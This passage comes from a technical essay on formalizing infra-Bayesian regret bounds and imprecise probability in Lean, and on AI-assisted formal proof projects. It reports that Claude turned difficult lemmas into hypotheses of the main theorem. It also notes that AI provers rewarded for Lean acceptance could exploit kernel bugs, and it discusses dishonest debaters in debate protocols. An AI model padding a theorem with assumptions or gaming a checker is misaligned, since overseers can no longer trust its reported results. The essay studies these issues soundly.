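*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) drops the linear equations and allows any credal sets. Its central quantity, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much an agent might have to lose given its current beliefs. The coefficient depends on an estimate, which gives each arm a distribution over outcomes, and on a tolerance ε.

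For two distributions p and q, the squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus the sum of √(p(o)q(o)) over all outcomes o. The distance from an estimate to a credal set is the distance to its nearest member. The agent chooses probabilities for its arms, and an opponent then puts non-negative weights on the hypotheses, with a total of at most 1. The opponent maximizes the weighted average of

(the highest guarantee under the hypothesis) − (the estimated reward of the agent's choice).

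The weighted average of the squared distances must be at most ε², so the opponent can put a lot of weight only on hypotheses that the agent's choices would not distinguish from the estimate. The coefficient is the lowest value that the agent can limit the opponent to.

With the same safe and risky arms and ε² = 0.001, an agent that estimates the risky arm's win probability at 0.6 should choose that arm. This estimate is 0.1 below the 0.7 guaranteed under the optimistic hypothesis. The squared distance from 0.6 to the credal set "at least 0.7" is 0.0055, so the opponent can give this hypothesis a weight of at most 0.18, and the coefficient is 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018.

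If the estimate is 0.4, the safe arm looks better, but choosing it gives no information about the risky one. If the agent always chose the safe arm, the opponent could put full weight on the optimistic hypothesis, causing a shortfall of 0.2. Trying the risky arm about 21% of the time minimizes the coefficient, at 0.041, so the formula determines how much the agent should explore.

The algorithm, called Estimations to Decisions, obtains an estimate in each round, chooses the probabilities that minimize the coefficient and discards hypotheses that have drifted too far from the estimates. Let β bound the total squared distance between the estimates and any true hypothesis, and let α bound the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward. If both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ and ε² = β/N, then regret is at most

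2N × (the largest coefficient for any estimate) + α + 2Nδ.

The second bound is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimate stays at 0.9. The hypothesis allows 0.9, so the distance is 0 in every round, but over 10,000 rounds the agent overestimates its total reward by 1,000.

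For finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, the estimates come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market's odds are the estimate. Suppose the odds give heads a probability of 1/2, but under one hypothesis the probability is at least 0.9. That hypothesis's bettor has their wealth multiplied by 1.45 after heads and by 0.55 after tails. On average, the bettor breaks even if the market's odds are correct and gains at least 36% if the hypothesis is true. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. No bettor can therefore keep winning indefinitely, so the odds must move towards any true hypothesis. Another bettor profits when the estimates are too optimistic.

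With |H| hypotheses, the market achieves β = ln(2|H|/δ), and α grows with √N. For the safe and risky arms over 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.0001, this gives β = 10.6 and ε² of about 0.001, as above. The regret bound is then at least 1,400, far weaker than the 201 from the simple rule. A general theorem can't use the details of one problem, but this comparison would be a useful test for a formalization.

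For Kosoy's linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor D_Z² to D_Z. They also study robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary chooses each transition from a credal set. With S states, A actions, N episodes of length H, and expected rewards scaled so that some permitted adversary keeps their sum at most 1, regret is Õ(H√(S³AN)). An earlier bound grows with N^(2/3). After adjusting for the scaling, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the new bound is smaller once N exceeds roughly S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient.

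The best policy in hindsight would be too demanding a benchmark for the agent in these processes. Appel and Kosoy cite a result showing that regret against that policy can grow exponentially with episode length.

Their lower bound shows that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, regret cannot grow as slowly as any power of N with exponent less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good estimates are available, the algorithm succeeds. Neither result covers a coefficient that alternates between fast and slow decline, although it isn't clear that any set of hypotheses has one. A formal statement would have to keep the conditions on limits separate.

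### Predicting sets without probabilities

In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for each input instead of a credal set. The learner also predicts a set of labels, and the prediction is correct if it contains the observed label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. A set of labels corresponds to the credal set of all distributions on those labels, but the definitions and main theorems don't require probability.

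Suppose the inputs are numbers and the labels are 0 and 1. One unknown number k can only have the label 1, while every other number can have either label. When the learner sees a number, it can predict {0, 1}, which is a mistake if the number is k. It can also predict {1}, which is a mistake if the label is 0. The learner never finds out about the first kind of mistake.

Over 10,000 rounds, the learner can keep its mistakes to at most 199. It predicts {0, 1} the first 100 times a number appears, and {1} after that. If a number ever has the label 0, it isn't k, and the learner predicts {0, 1} for it from then on. The learner makes at most 100 mistakes on k and at most one on each other number that appears more than 100 times. At most 99 numbers can appear that often.

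An adversary can force 100 mistakes over the same number of rounds. It keeps showing one number with the label 1 until the learner predicts {1}, and then reveals the label 0. Either the learner makes a mistake on one number after another, or it keeps predicting {0, 1} for some number that may turn out to be k.

Kosoy proves that, for every class of hypotheses with finitely many labels, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows with √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. Only the first and last cases occur in ordinary online learning. The exact minimum is the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force by following a tree of inputs and labels. With 1,000 possible values of k, this dimension reaches 999 if there are enough rounds, whereas a learner with an ordinary class of 1,000 hypotheses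 can always keep to 9 mistakes or fewer.

The algorithm behind the √N bound gives each hypothesis a weight that grows with the mistakes the learner would have made if that hypothesis were true. It predicts a label when the hypotheses that allow it hold a large enough share of the total weight. With 20 possible values of k and weights that grow by 10% per mistake, that share is 91.7%. If the same number keeps appearing with the label 1, the algorithm predicts {0, 1} six times and then switches to {1}, much like the simple rule above.

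The theorems assume that some hypothesis in the class allows every observed label. Kosoy defers the case where no hypothesis does this, and reports that first attempts suggest the classical methods fail there.

### What the libraries supply

Infra-Bayes learnability needs the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Mathlib contains, because a discounted loss depends on the whole infinite history. The regret bounds for N rounds don't need the theorem, since composing N Markov kernels is enough to construct a distribution over N rounds.

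Mathlib probably contains the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, but someone would have to check whether its form suits an adversary who reacts to the agent's choices. Sion's minimax theorem should help with the step where Appel and Kosoy rewrite their coefficient without the constraint on distances. The convex geometry in Kosoy's thesis relies mostly on standard facts about volumes of scaled bodies, separating hyperplanes and compactness.

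The formalizations of Markov decision processes in Isabelle and Lean could supply the benchmark for defining regret, at least for credal sets with finitely many corners, but they include no agent that has to learn the transition probabilities. The Lean learning-theory project with a Choquet capacity instead deals with sets that arise from infinite classes and may not be measurable. Measurability also matters for IUCB, whose choice of arm must be a measurable function of past outcomes, but every such function is measurable when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

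In the table, an asterisk marks an estimate not found in any of the sources. "Finite" means finitely many actions, observations and hypotheses, unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Theorem | Missing definitions* | Missing lemmas* | Could someone check a finite version today?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed example, regret at most 201 | Adversary; worst-case regret | None beyond Azuma–Hoeffding | Yes |
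| Continuity of crisp causal laws | Policies, environments and laws; possibly the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance | Uniform bound over environments | Yes, even with infinitely many environments |
| Optimal policies learn a learnable collection | Discounted loss; learnability | Existence of optimal policies | Yes |
| √N bound for linear bandits | IUCB; the parameters R and S | Slicing lemma; comparison of norms | Probably, with D_W in place of D_W^(5/6) |
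| Regret bound from the coefficient | Hellinger distance to a credal set; the coefficient | Link between the coefficient and regret | Yes |
| Accuracy of the betting market | Bettors and odds | Convexity of the squared distance; constant total wealth | Yes |
| √N bound for robust Markov decision processes | Robust processes; the modified distance | Special estimator for infinitely many hypotheses | Not without a large project |
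| Mistakes equal the ambiguous Littlestone dimension | Ambiguous trees and their rank | Induction on the number of rounds | Yes |
| √N bound on mistakes | Weighted algorithm | Bound on the growth of the weights | Yes |

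## What would a machine-checked proof establish about these results?

A machine-checked proof would establish that a theorem follows from its stated hypotheses and definitions, if the checker works. Some published proofs in infra-Bayesianism have gaps, so this would be useful even if all the gaps described in the previous section can be repaired. Checking can't show that the definitions capture what people care about, or that a real AI system satisfies the hypotheses.

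### What checking adds

Lean accepts a theorem only if its proof derives the conclusion from the hypotheses in the statement. Chau and colleagues' lemma about Choquet integrals omits a hypothesis about the core, so nobody could have proved it in Lean without adding that hypothesis.

A proof assistant also doesn't let people skip steps. Lean would have exposed the gap in the published proof about learnable collections, because Mathlib's theorem for exchanging a limit with an infinite sum requires a proof that every term has a limit.

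People can build on a machine-checked theorem without reading its proof. *Asking the Right Question* (Brando Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof too long for most people to audit. A checked proof would save readers less work in infra-Bayesianism, because to understand the learnability theorem they would still have to read the definitions of policies, environments, credal sets, causal laws, discounted loss and regret. A mistake in any of these definitions changes the theorem.

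A proof can pass a machine check without anyone understanding it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, roughly nine times the size of Mathlib in 2025. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed that the code states the Riemann Hypothesis correctly, compiles and passes independent checkers, but nobody has published a readable explanation. An explanation would matter more than usual in alignment theory, because real systems will satisfy a theorem's hypotheses only approximately, and people need to know what happens to the conclusion when a hypothesis is slightly false.

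### A correction from a reader

Lean would catch the kind of mistake about policies mentioned earlier, from a 2025 introduction to credal sets in infra-Bayesianism. The introduction treated functions defined on some histories as a subset of the functions defined on all histories. A reader objected in the comments, and the person who replied agreed that the set of policies should be a quotient.

Suppose an agent acts twice, going left or right each time, and observes nothing in between. A function on all histories specifies the first action, the action after "left" and the action after "right", so there are 8 such functions. But an agent that starts by going left never reaches the history "right", so its choice there makes no difference. The 8 functions therefore represent only 4 policies, and the quotient merges the functions that behave identically. In Lean, a function on some histories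 has a different type from a function on all of them, so the original description would not have compiled.

The mistake is harmless, because the existence of optimal policies relies on compactness, and a quotient of a compact space is still compact. The same reader also objected, mistakenly, that one could describe any open set of policies by restricting the action at each history separately. When challenged, they found a counterexample themselves. The set of infinite sequences that contain a 1 is open, but no separate restriction on each position describes it.

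We can't estimate from this one case how often such texts contain errors. We know about the mistake because somebody noticed it, and nobody counted the other definitions that readers checked and found correct. The errors described in earlier sections don't give a rate either, since nobody chose those proofs at random. The case does show that a mistake can survive in a text whose author discussed the subject with Kosoy and Appel and got comments from two other people on a draft.

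Someone could estimate how many lemmas need a different statement by formalizing a random sample and counting those that do. Even if none of 30 sampled lemmas did, the true share could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

### The debate theorem

The closest precedent in alignment theory concerns debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study questions that people could settle by a very long chain of judgements, such as whether every passage of a long contract is correct. They show that, under certain assumptions, the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the chain. They also formalized their main theorem about uncertain judgements in Lean 4.

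*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) gives the code for the protocol, whose players are Alice, Bob and Vera. At each step, Alice states a probability p that the answer is yes. If Bob accepts p, a random draw makes the answer yes with that probability. If Bob rejects p, Vera tests it against human judgements, and her verdict ends the debate. If Bob never rejects a probability, the answer to the last step is the result.

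The theorem assumes that small changes in the judgements don't add up to a large change in the result. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every judgement by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most Kδ. Telling apart two probabilities that differ by about 1/K takes on the order of K² samples, regardless of the length of the chain.

The formalized theorem has completeness and soundness of 3/5. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 against any Bob, and if it is no, an honest Bob wins with at least that probability against any Alice. Irving, who called his statement of the theorem "pretty lazy", explained that both numbers are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. With 101 independent debates, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

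The paper defines soundness in the opposite way from Lean, as the highest probability that the judge accepts a wrong "yes". The paper requires this number to be below 1/2, so Lean's 3/5 corresponds to 2/5 in the paper. Someone who read the Lean result with the paper's definition in mind would conclude that the protocol doesn't work.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, states that the formalization doesn't cover memory use and counts only queries to human judgement toward running time. The paper's other efficiency claims therefore rest on a proof that only humans have checked.

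The formalization also changed the definition of the Lipschitz condition. The paper's version compares every possible pair of judges, while the Lean version compares only the actual judge with every other, so the Lean theorem covers more cases. Suppose a computation sends a judge 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If a judge is almost certain to answer yes each time, a small change in the probabilities has a large effect. The paper's condition includes such judges, so it needs K = 1,000. But if the actual judge answers each question by flipping a fair coin, K = 2 is enough for the Lean condition.

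Irving describes the theorem as fairly simple and the project as an exercise that taught him the differences between Lean 3 and Lean 4. He doesn't report any mistake in the paper's proof. He found Mathlib's type for discrete distributions inconvenient, because it allows infinitely many outcomes and so requires proofs that expected values exist. He wrote his own type for distributions with finite support, though he wasn't sure this was the right choice. A library of credal sets would also have to choose between Mathlib's type and one limited to finite support.

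### Correct proofs of the wrong claim

Brando Miranda writes that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all". This could easily happen with learnability, which requires a single family of policies that works for every law in the collection. If somebody accidentally swapped the order of the quantifiers in Lean, the definition would require only that each law have some family of policies that works for it. The agent could then use a different policy for each law, as if it already knew which law was true, so the definition would no longer have anything to do with learning. Every collection would count as learnable, even the one in which pressing the wrong button first means maximum loss forever, and Lean would accept a short proof of this.

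Failed proofs expose some of these mistakes. With the swapped definition, optimal policies no longer learn every learnable collection, because no policy does well under both laws of the button problem. Anyone who tried to prove that they do would get stuck and might then find the mistake.

Contradictory conditions are harder to notice because they make proofs easier. If a translation error made the nine conditions on an infra-Bayesian belief function contradict each other, no such function would exist. Any claim about all such functions would then be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

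A library can guard against both problems by proving examples. It could show that Ellsberg's urn is a credal set and that the gamble paying 2, 1 and 0 has lower expectation 2/3. This example would catch the nested infimum, which gives 0. Theorems that connect two definitions are also good tests. The envelope theorem would probably fail if the definition of either credal sets or lower previsions were wrong.

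### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel had a serious bug until July 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's main developer, explained the cause in an August postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

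The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To handle such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type has a parameter that none of its data uses, the parameter disappears from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid one could lead to a proof of "False". De Moura considers this a programming error and not a flaw in Lean's logic. His team had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

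Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. But ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean checks the missing parameter before passing the definition to the kernel. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug also affected users of comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

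Independent checkers help, but they can have bugs too. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, did not have this bug. Kumar's proof still passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a second, unrelated bug, which its developers had just fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developers had ported that part of the code from Lean's kernel.

On July 22, Lean's developers also fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though that one did not affect comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in a text-handling function outside the kernel could make Lean mark a nonsensical proof as checked. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that other systems, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too.

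For a library of imprecise probability, these bugs are a much smaller risk than bad definitions. People who write ordinary proofs are unlikely to hit them by accident, and after a fix they can recheck the same files with the new version. The risk is greater for proofs from AI systems that are rewarded whenever Lean accepts their output.

### Assumptions about real systems

The debate theorem treats human judgement as an oracle that answers each query independently at random. If most people misjudge a question in the same way, asking more of them doesn't help, and the theorem counts their answer as correct anyway. Another key limitation, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, is that the AI systems must be able to explain their reasoning in enough detail for people to judge it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a new protocol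 for cases in which a dishonest debater gives an argument whose flaw the honest one can't feasibly find. The earlier Lean proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the new protocol.

The regret bounds similarly require the environment to satisfy one of the agent's hypotheses and the agent to follow a particular algorithm. A proof about Kosoy's algorithm for linear bandits doesn't apply to a neural network that has learned to behave differently.

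Safeguarded AI, a research programme funded by the UK agency ARIA, makes this dependence on assumptions explicit. It aims to deploy an AI system only after a verified checker has accepted a proof that the system is safe in a mathematical model of its surroundings. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) requires teams of humans to audit these models, because the proofs assume the models are correct.

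In the thesis, Dalrymple does call for imprecise probability in the models, though he uses other words. He wants them to combine ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, which means uncertainty without probabilities, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution. He suggests three mathematical structures, all built on convex sets of distributions. One comes from Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, and an appendix includes the question of whether researchers can unify it with a very similar structure from work on program semantics. In both, the total probability can be less than 1, as it is for programs that may never stop. ARIA also lists imprecise probability among the areas of expertise it sought when choosing the programme's theory teams.

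The safety guarantee is a statement about a set of distributions. It requires the probability of an unsafe outcome to be at most p% for every plausible starting condition, which means the upper probability of that outcome must be at most p%.

Much of the existing formal work would be too narrow for this purpose, because Dalrymple wants models whose states need not be finite or discrete, and the existing proofs about weakest preexpectations use discrete distributions. Participants in a workshop for the programme also asked whether the order of random and unknown choices could be swapped by naming the unknown choices, as Liell-Cock and Staton do. ARIA has since updated the thesis, so these requirements from 2024 may have changed.

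### Whether to formalize now or wait

People disagree about whether to formalize a theory while its definitions are still changing. The argument for waiting is that later changes may waste much of the work. Kosoy and Appel changed their minds about upper completion several times, and each change would have affected the duality theorem. Dvořák's advice to settle all definitions before proving anything also suggests that parts of infra-Bayesianism aren't ready to be formalized.

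The opposite view is that people settle definitions by formalizing them. Formalizing the credal-set introduction in Lean would have required deciding what a policy is, and the debate project ended up with a weaker condition than the paper's. In *lunatic at large's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer urges people who want AI-written proofs in theoretical alignment to formalize the statements of their questions soon. At the time, Mathlib contained almost no game theory.

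The definition of regret shows what a machine-checked proof could add. Readers of the credal-set introduction found it odd to average regret over laws but assume the worst within each law. One reply was that an agent could instead have a credal set of priors over the laws. If an agent choosing between the safe and risky arms from the previous section always picks the risky one for 10,000 rounds, its regret is 0 under the optimistic hypothesis and 2,000 under the cautious one.

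| Assumption about the cautious hypothesis | Regret |
|---|---|
| Probability 1/2 | 1,000 |
| Probability between 0.1 and 0.3 | 600 |
| No assumption | 2,000 |

The first and last rows are special cases of a credal set of priors, in which the set contains one prior or every prior. If a library used the general definition, many lemmas would need only one proof to cover all three versions. People could still disagree about which version to use.

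It seems best to decide separately for each part of the theory whether to formalize it. Crisp causal laws need only small repairs, such as the one to the definition of a policy, so they are about as ready to formalize as lower previsions and credal sets. For general infradistributions, starting with functionals would avoid the disagreement about upper completion. Infra-Bayesian logic isn't ready for a library, but Lean could already check the counterexamples that rule out the candidate categories.

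## Can AI theorem provers build the missing library?

AI systems can very probably write most of the missing theory for finitely many outcomes. In 2026, several people used them to build large Lean developments without writing any of the code themselves, and some of these include definitions that Mathlib lacked. Somebody still has to choose the definitions and check that the formal statements match the intended theorems. Judging from these projects, the finite theory would take one to ten working days of supervision. The time needed for the theory of infinitely many outcomes is much harder to estimate.

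### One theorem or a whole theory

In autoformalization, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Most research on it deals with single statements. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) argues that real projects usually have to build a whole theory, because a theorem cannot be stated until its terms are defined.

Their example is Euclidean geometry. The lowest layer contains points, some basic relations and the axioms. The next layer defines angles and triangles, and another adds notation and lemmas. People need all of these before they can state and prove Pythagoras's theorem. The best method they know of scores 71.4% on translating statements in the top layer, but people must first formalize everything underneath. They know of no method that attempts the lower layers.

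Mathlib also lacks the definitions that Schmeidler's theorem about the Choquet integral needs. A system that translates one statement at a time would have to invent them, and it might define a capacity differently in the next theorem.

Checking whether a translation is correct is also hard. Testing whether it is logically equivalent to an expert's translation isn't enough, because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent. Such a test would accept "1 + 1 = 2" as a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Limiting the steps that the test may use helps. According to Min and colleagues, 98% of the pairs that one such checker accepts are correct matches, but it recognizes only 48% of the correct translations. The experts' translations aren't reliable either. Other researchers corrected 118 mistakes in 371 problems in ProofNet, a standard benchmark. The only benchmark for definitions contains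 86 of them.

The argument about definitions seems right, and it applies directly to imprecise probability. But Min and colleagues focus mainly on automatic methods. A person supervising a general coding agent can already get a whole theory formalized, including its definitions.

### What recent projects took

The clearest example is *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026), which formalizes a theorem about charged plasma that Mathlib's definitions could not express. Google's Gemini wrote the proof in ordinary mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into 10,445 lines of Lean, including 28 definitions, and sent difficult lemmas to Aristotle, an automated prover. Of 220 submissions, Aristotle proved 111 and disproved 28. Ilin wrote no code but supervised for about 50 hours over ten days.

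Much of this supervision went into stopping Claude from assuming what it was supposed to prove. When a lemma was difficult, Claude tended to add it to the main theorem as a hypothesis. After four days the theorem had 42 hypotheses. The final version has 12, and a separate theorem shows that they don't contradict each other.

People sometimes deliberately assume the hard part of a proof. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) covers results in decision theory, including one on attitudes to ambiguity. For two deep representation theorems, the Lean versions take the main construction as a hypothesis, clearly labeled in the documentation. Someone could "formalize" Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem in the same way by assuming the envelope theorem, so finding the theorem's name in a Lean project doesn't show that the project proves it.

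Freer (2026), in *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, formalized a theorem by de Finetti, the founder of the betting approach. If the order of an endless sequence of observations makes no difference to its probability, the sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every observation independently from it. Freer's library contains three proofs, two of them for a narrower class of sequences. All three have to reach the same intermediate result before a shared ending, which gave him a check on the AI's work. Mathlib has plenty of ordinary probability, but each proof needed something Mathlib lacked, such as a theory of martingales that run backwards in time (Freer (2026), in *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*).

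*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalized a large part of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule learned from data works on new data. It reports that Claude Code proved about 15% of the results alone and another 30% from a sketch. About 40% required a full proof in ordinary language, and people had to step in for the remaining 15%. Vague instructions failed roughly 70% of the time. A structured task description, with the exact statement and a detailed plan, reduced the failure rate to about 15%.

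FormalSLT, the library described in *From Agents to Axioms*, covers some of the same subject with a different workflow. AI agents proposed changes, which could enter the library only if Lean compiled them, nothing was left unproved and the proofs used no extra axioms. These checks don't test whether a statement means what it should. In a run of 61 hours and 39 minutes, the agents proposed 67 changes, and 60 were accepted.

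*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) formalizes research papers in economics and computation one at a time. An AI agent extracts a paper's definitions and theorems, formalizes them, and moves anything useful for other papers into a shared library. Each paper has a short file containing only its main definitions and statements, so a person can check them without reading the proofs. By June 2026, *EconCSLib* contained 11 complete formalizations and 3 partial ones.

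Clawristotle (2026) hosts Ilin's project and a second one, on a theorem in algebraic geometry. The second project has half as much code but cost more than twice as much, or about five times as much per line.

| Project | Lean code | Duration | Human time | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's theorem | Over 42,000 lines | About 3 months | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI4SLT | About 30,000 lines | Not reported | About 500 hours of supervision | Not reported |
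| FormalSLT | 20,080 lines | One run of 61 hours 39 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
| EconCSLib | 388 to 142,131 lines per paper | Not reported | Regular monitoring | About $16,400 at list prices, for 13 papers and about 5 in progress |
| Clawristotle, plasma | 10,445 lines | 10 days | About 50 hours | About $6,300 at list prices; Ilin paid $200 |
| Clawristotle, algebraic geometry | 5,061 lines | 35 days | Not reported | About $15,000 |

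Some of the costs are list prices because Ilin and Garg used subscriptions, which are far cheaper than paying for each word the model processes.

AI companies work on a larger scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. Such releases are a poor guide to what a small group would have to spend. In *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean*, Bedrossian (2026) notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power went into the Lean proof of its earlier Navier–Stokes result.

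### Tau Ceti

A theory doesn't need its own repository. Tau Ceti is a Lean library in which AI systems write all the code, following plans that people write and approve. According to the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, Tau Ceti launched in July 2026. It builds on Mathlib and follows Mathlib's choice of definitions. AI reviewers judge every contribution against rules that people wrote, including instructions to look for incorrect translations and for statements that are true only because their conditions contradict each other.

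Imprecise probability isn't among Tau Ceti's plans. In early December 2026, its README listed six areas: partial differential equations and five topics from algebra, geometry, topology and number theory. The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 includes four of them. Neither list indexes the code, so the library could still contain, say, a definition of a capacity that another proof needed. The library's generated documentation, which covers every definition, would show whether it does.

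Anyone can propose a new area for Tau Ceti. Its scope is foundational mathematics, defined roughly as what graduate students at a specialist conference would know. The envelope theorem and Schmeidler's theorem fit that description. Kosoy and Appel's regret bounds probably don't, because results from recent research papers belong in separate projects.

If somebody wrote a plan for imprecise probability and the human reviewers accepted it, AI contributors could start on it, and whoever ran them would pay for the AI use. Tau Ceti doesn't submit its code to Mathlib, so the theory would still be missing there, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt the code. Other projects could use the theory right away, and Reservoir's *TauCeti* page already lists nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti.

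### What stays scarce

AI systems will supply definitions if nobody else does, but their choices can cause trouble later. EconCSLib defines convex functions itself, although Mathlib already does, so its users have to check that the two definitions agree. In AI4SLT, the "metric entropy" of a set is the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover it. If no finite number is enough, the definition gives 0, as if the set were a single point. The main theorem excludes such sets, so it is correct, but anyone who reuses the definition elsewhere could easily get a wrong result. For credal sets, the choice between finitely and countably additive distributions matters much more than either of these choices.

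Changing a definition does take less work when AI can produce proofs easily. Ilin proved most of his theorem from a list of properties that space should have, then showed that his concrete model of space has them. When he had to revise the model, the main argument didn't change. Someone who proved infra-Bayesian results from the properties of a functional could revise the definition of upper completion in the same way. This weakens the case for waiting until Kosoy and Appel's definitions settle.

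Checking statements is slower, and AI systems can't yet do it alone. When Ilin announced his result, Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, found a mistake in the one line he checked. The theorem was supposed to be about smooth functions, but the symbol in the code meant "analytic", a stronger condition. Zhang and colleagues caught three false statements that had passed several rounds of AI review. In each case the AI kept failing to find a proof and proposed larger and larger changes to the code, until a person constructed a counterexample.

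Garg's workflow includes an automatic check in which one AI system translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. The check found a match for 290 of the 293 statements in the 14 papers. When Garg wrote, people had reviewed only 10 of them and were unsure about 2.

This kind of check would probably miss the faulty definition of a least expected value described at the start, which gives 0 for the urn. Its Lean notation looks like "the infimum over all p in C", so the first system would most likely write that, and the second would report a match. An automated prover is more likely to catch the error, because it should fail or prove the opposite when asked to prove that the gamble paying 2, 1 and 0 is worth 2/3.

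Making code easier to write also makes duplication more likely. At least three Lean projects cover overlapping parts of statistical learning theory: AI4SLT, FormalSLT and the library described in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025). Two unrelated projects were both called EconCSLib until Garg renamed his to AppliedModelingLib. Choquet capacities already have two definitions in Lean, and AI systems could soon produce many more.

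Several registries may help. Contributors to Tau Ceti can announce what they are working on. Palomar, another project of the Lean FRO, records checked results with their exact statements. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive of independent projects, similar in purpose to Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs. Lean Machine Learning promises in its *Roadmap* definitions that people have checked and tools for analysing randomized algorithms, so the project might be a natural place for regret bounds.

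Somebody also has to keep the code working as Lean and Mathlib change. Without such maintenance, the latest version of Bel-Games doesn't run on any release since Coq was renamed Rocq. Tau Ceti automatically selects a recent version of Mathlib and lets AI workers repair whatever breaks. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, discusses a different proposal, which is to delete every file that stops compiling and hope that somebody restores it. The blogger would rather keep the files and mark the broken proofs as missing. This would matter a lot for a young theory, because deleting the file that defines credal sets would break everything that mentions them, while marking a proof as missing lets the rest compile.

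### An estimate for the finite theory

The most useful comparison, and the smallest, is a Lean proof of about 200 lines in *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026). It proves a basic theorem of finance about markets with finitely many assets and possible outcomes, where anyone can buy or sell each asset at a fixed price. In such a market, either some combination of trades never loses money and sometimes makes money, or some distribution gives every outcome a positive probability and every trade an expected gain of 0.

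The finite envelope theorem is similar to the finance theorem proved in Lean, because both proofs have to produce a distribution from a list of prices. The envelope theorem is somewhat harder, since buying and selling prices can differ and every gamble has a price. Judging by the Lean proof, it would probably take a few hundred lines.

The line counts below are unsourced estimates. They assume that the AI uses Mathlib's results on convex sets and an existing proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

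| Part of the finite theory | Estimated lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Definitions and basic lemmas | 200–500 |
| Envelope theorem, including uniqueness | 200–800 |
| Choquet integral and Schmeidler's theorem | 400–1,200 |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem | 500–1,800 |
| Ellsberg's urn and other examples | 200–700 |
| Total | 1,500–5,000 |

Ilin's project produced about 210 lines per hour of supervision, and AI4SLT produced about 60. At these rates, the finite theory would take between 7 and 83 hours of supervision. Based on the two Clawristotle projects' costs per line, the AI use would cost between $900 and $15,000 at list prices, or much less with a subscription.

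An expert would also have to review perhaps 20 definitions and main theorems. If each takes half an hour to an hour, which is a guess, this adds 10 to 20 hours. That is manageable, unlike reviewing the hundreds of statements in EconCSLib.

The true figures could fall outside these ranges. AI-written code can be very long, and two of Garg's papers took more than 125,000 lines each. But the stronger models released since Ilin and Zhang and colleagues did their work probably need less supervision. The estimate is for a separate project, and getting the code into Mathlib would take longer because its reviewers expect general definitions and short, readable proofs.

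### Why the infinite theory is harder to estimate

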